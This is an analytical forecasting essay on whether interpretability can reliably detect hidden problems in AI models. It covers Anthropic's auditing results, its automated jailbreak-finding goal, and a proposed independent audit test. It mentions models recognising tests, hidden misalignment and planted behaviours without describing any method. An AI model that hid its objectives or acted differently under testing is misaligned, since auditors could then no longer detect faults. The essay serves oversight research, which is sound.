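Interpretability had made real progress by late 2026. In October Anthropic described interpretability methods as an important part of its overall assessment of whether models are aligned, and the audits of released models support this. But success in 12% to 15% of attempts at the hidden-objective game is far from reliable detection, even if pooling many attempts would raise the figure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some misalignment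 may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Anthropic will almost certainly miss its goal if the deadline is 1 January 2027, and meeting it by the end of 2027 is still possible but looks unlikely.

Anthropic has since set a goal that people can check. In February 2026 it undertook to build an automated method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the target date of 1 January 2027, the comparison that would determine success and the company's "moderate confidence" of achieving it. Anthropic finished nearly three months early. It reports that the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of eight test questions and three generations of safeguards. The company judged its own success, but outsiders can see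 the standard it used.

The early finish on the jailbreak goal is also a small caution against discounting every company deadline. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their own project to go faster than similar ones have, is still a good reason to doubt dates set by those doing the work. Anthropic also already had a technical path in mind for that goal, while it isn't even clear what a finished interpretability product would be.

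A version of Amodei's goal that someone could settle might read as follows:

> An organisation independent of the developer gives auditors 60 versions of AI models that are on sale when the test begins. Forty have one serious problem each, and the other 20 have no known serious problems. At least 20 of the problems arose in ordinary training and were discovered only later. The auditors may question the models and use any tool that reads activations or weights, but they can't see the training data. The answer is yes if, by 31 December 2027, the organisation reports that the auditors correctly described at least 26 of the 40 problems and raised false alarms on no more than two of the other 20 models. Otherwise the answer is no, including if nobody has run the test.

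The threshold is 26 because auditors who can find only half of such problems would have about a 4% chance of reaching it by luck. The test includes naturally arising problems because planted ones may be easier or harder to find. A company could supply the naturally arising ones by handing over an earlier version of a model whose faults it discovered later and hasn't yet made public.

Auditors might pass this test without learning anything from a model's internals, since a prompting tool alone found 58% of the planted behaviours in AuditBench. A second question should therefore be whether the auditors describe at least eight more problems than a group with the same time and budget that can only talk to the models. With 40 problems, a smaller gap could easily be luck. The two questions should stay separate because Amodei's wording doesn't require interpretability to beat other methods. A third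 could be the same question about SAEs in particular.

A reasonable estimate of the chance that the first question resolves yes might be about 10%. Auditing agents are improving quickly, and a well-funded team could pool thousands of attempts. The larger doubt is whether any company would give outsiders twenty of its own unpublished failures within a year. If one agreed, the probability should rise considerably.
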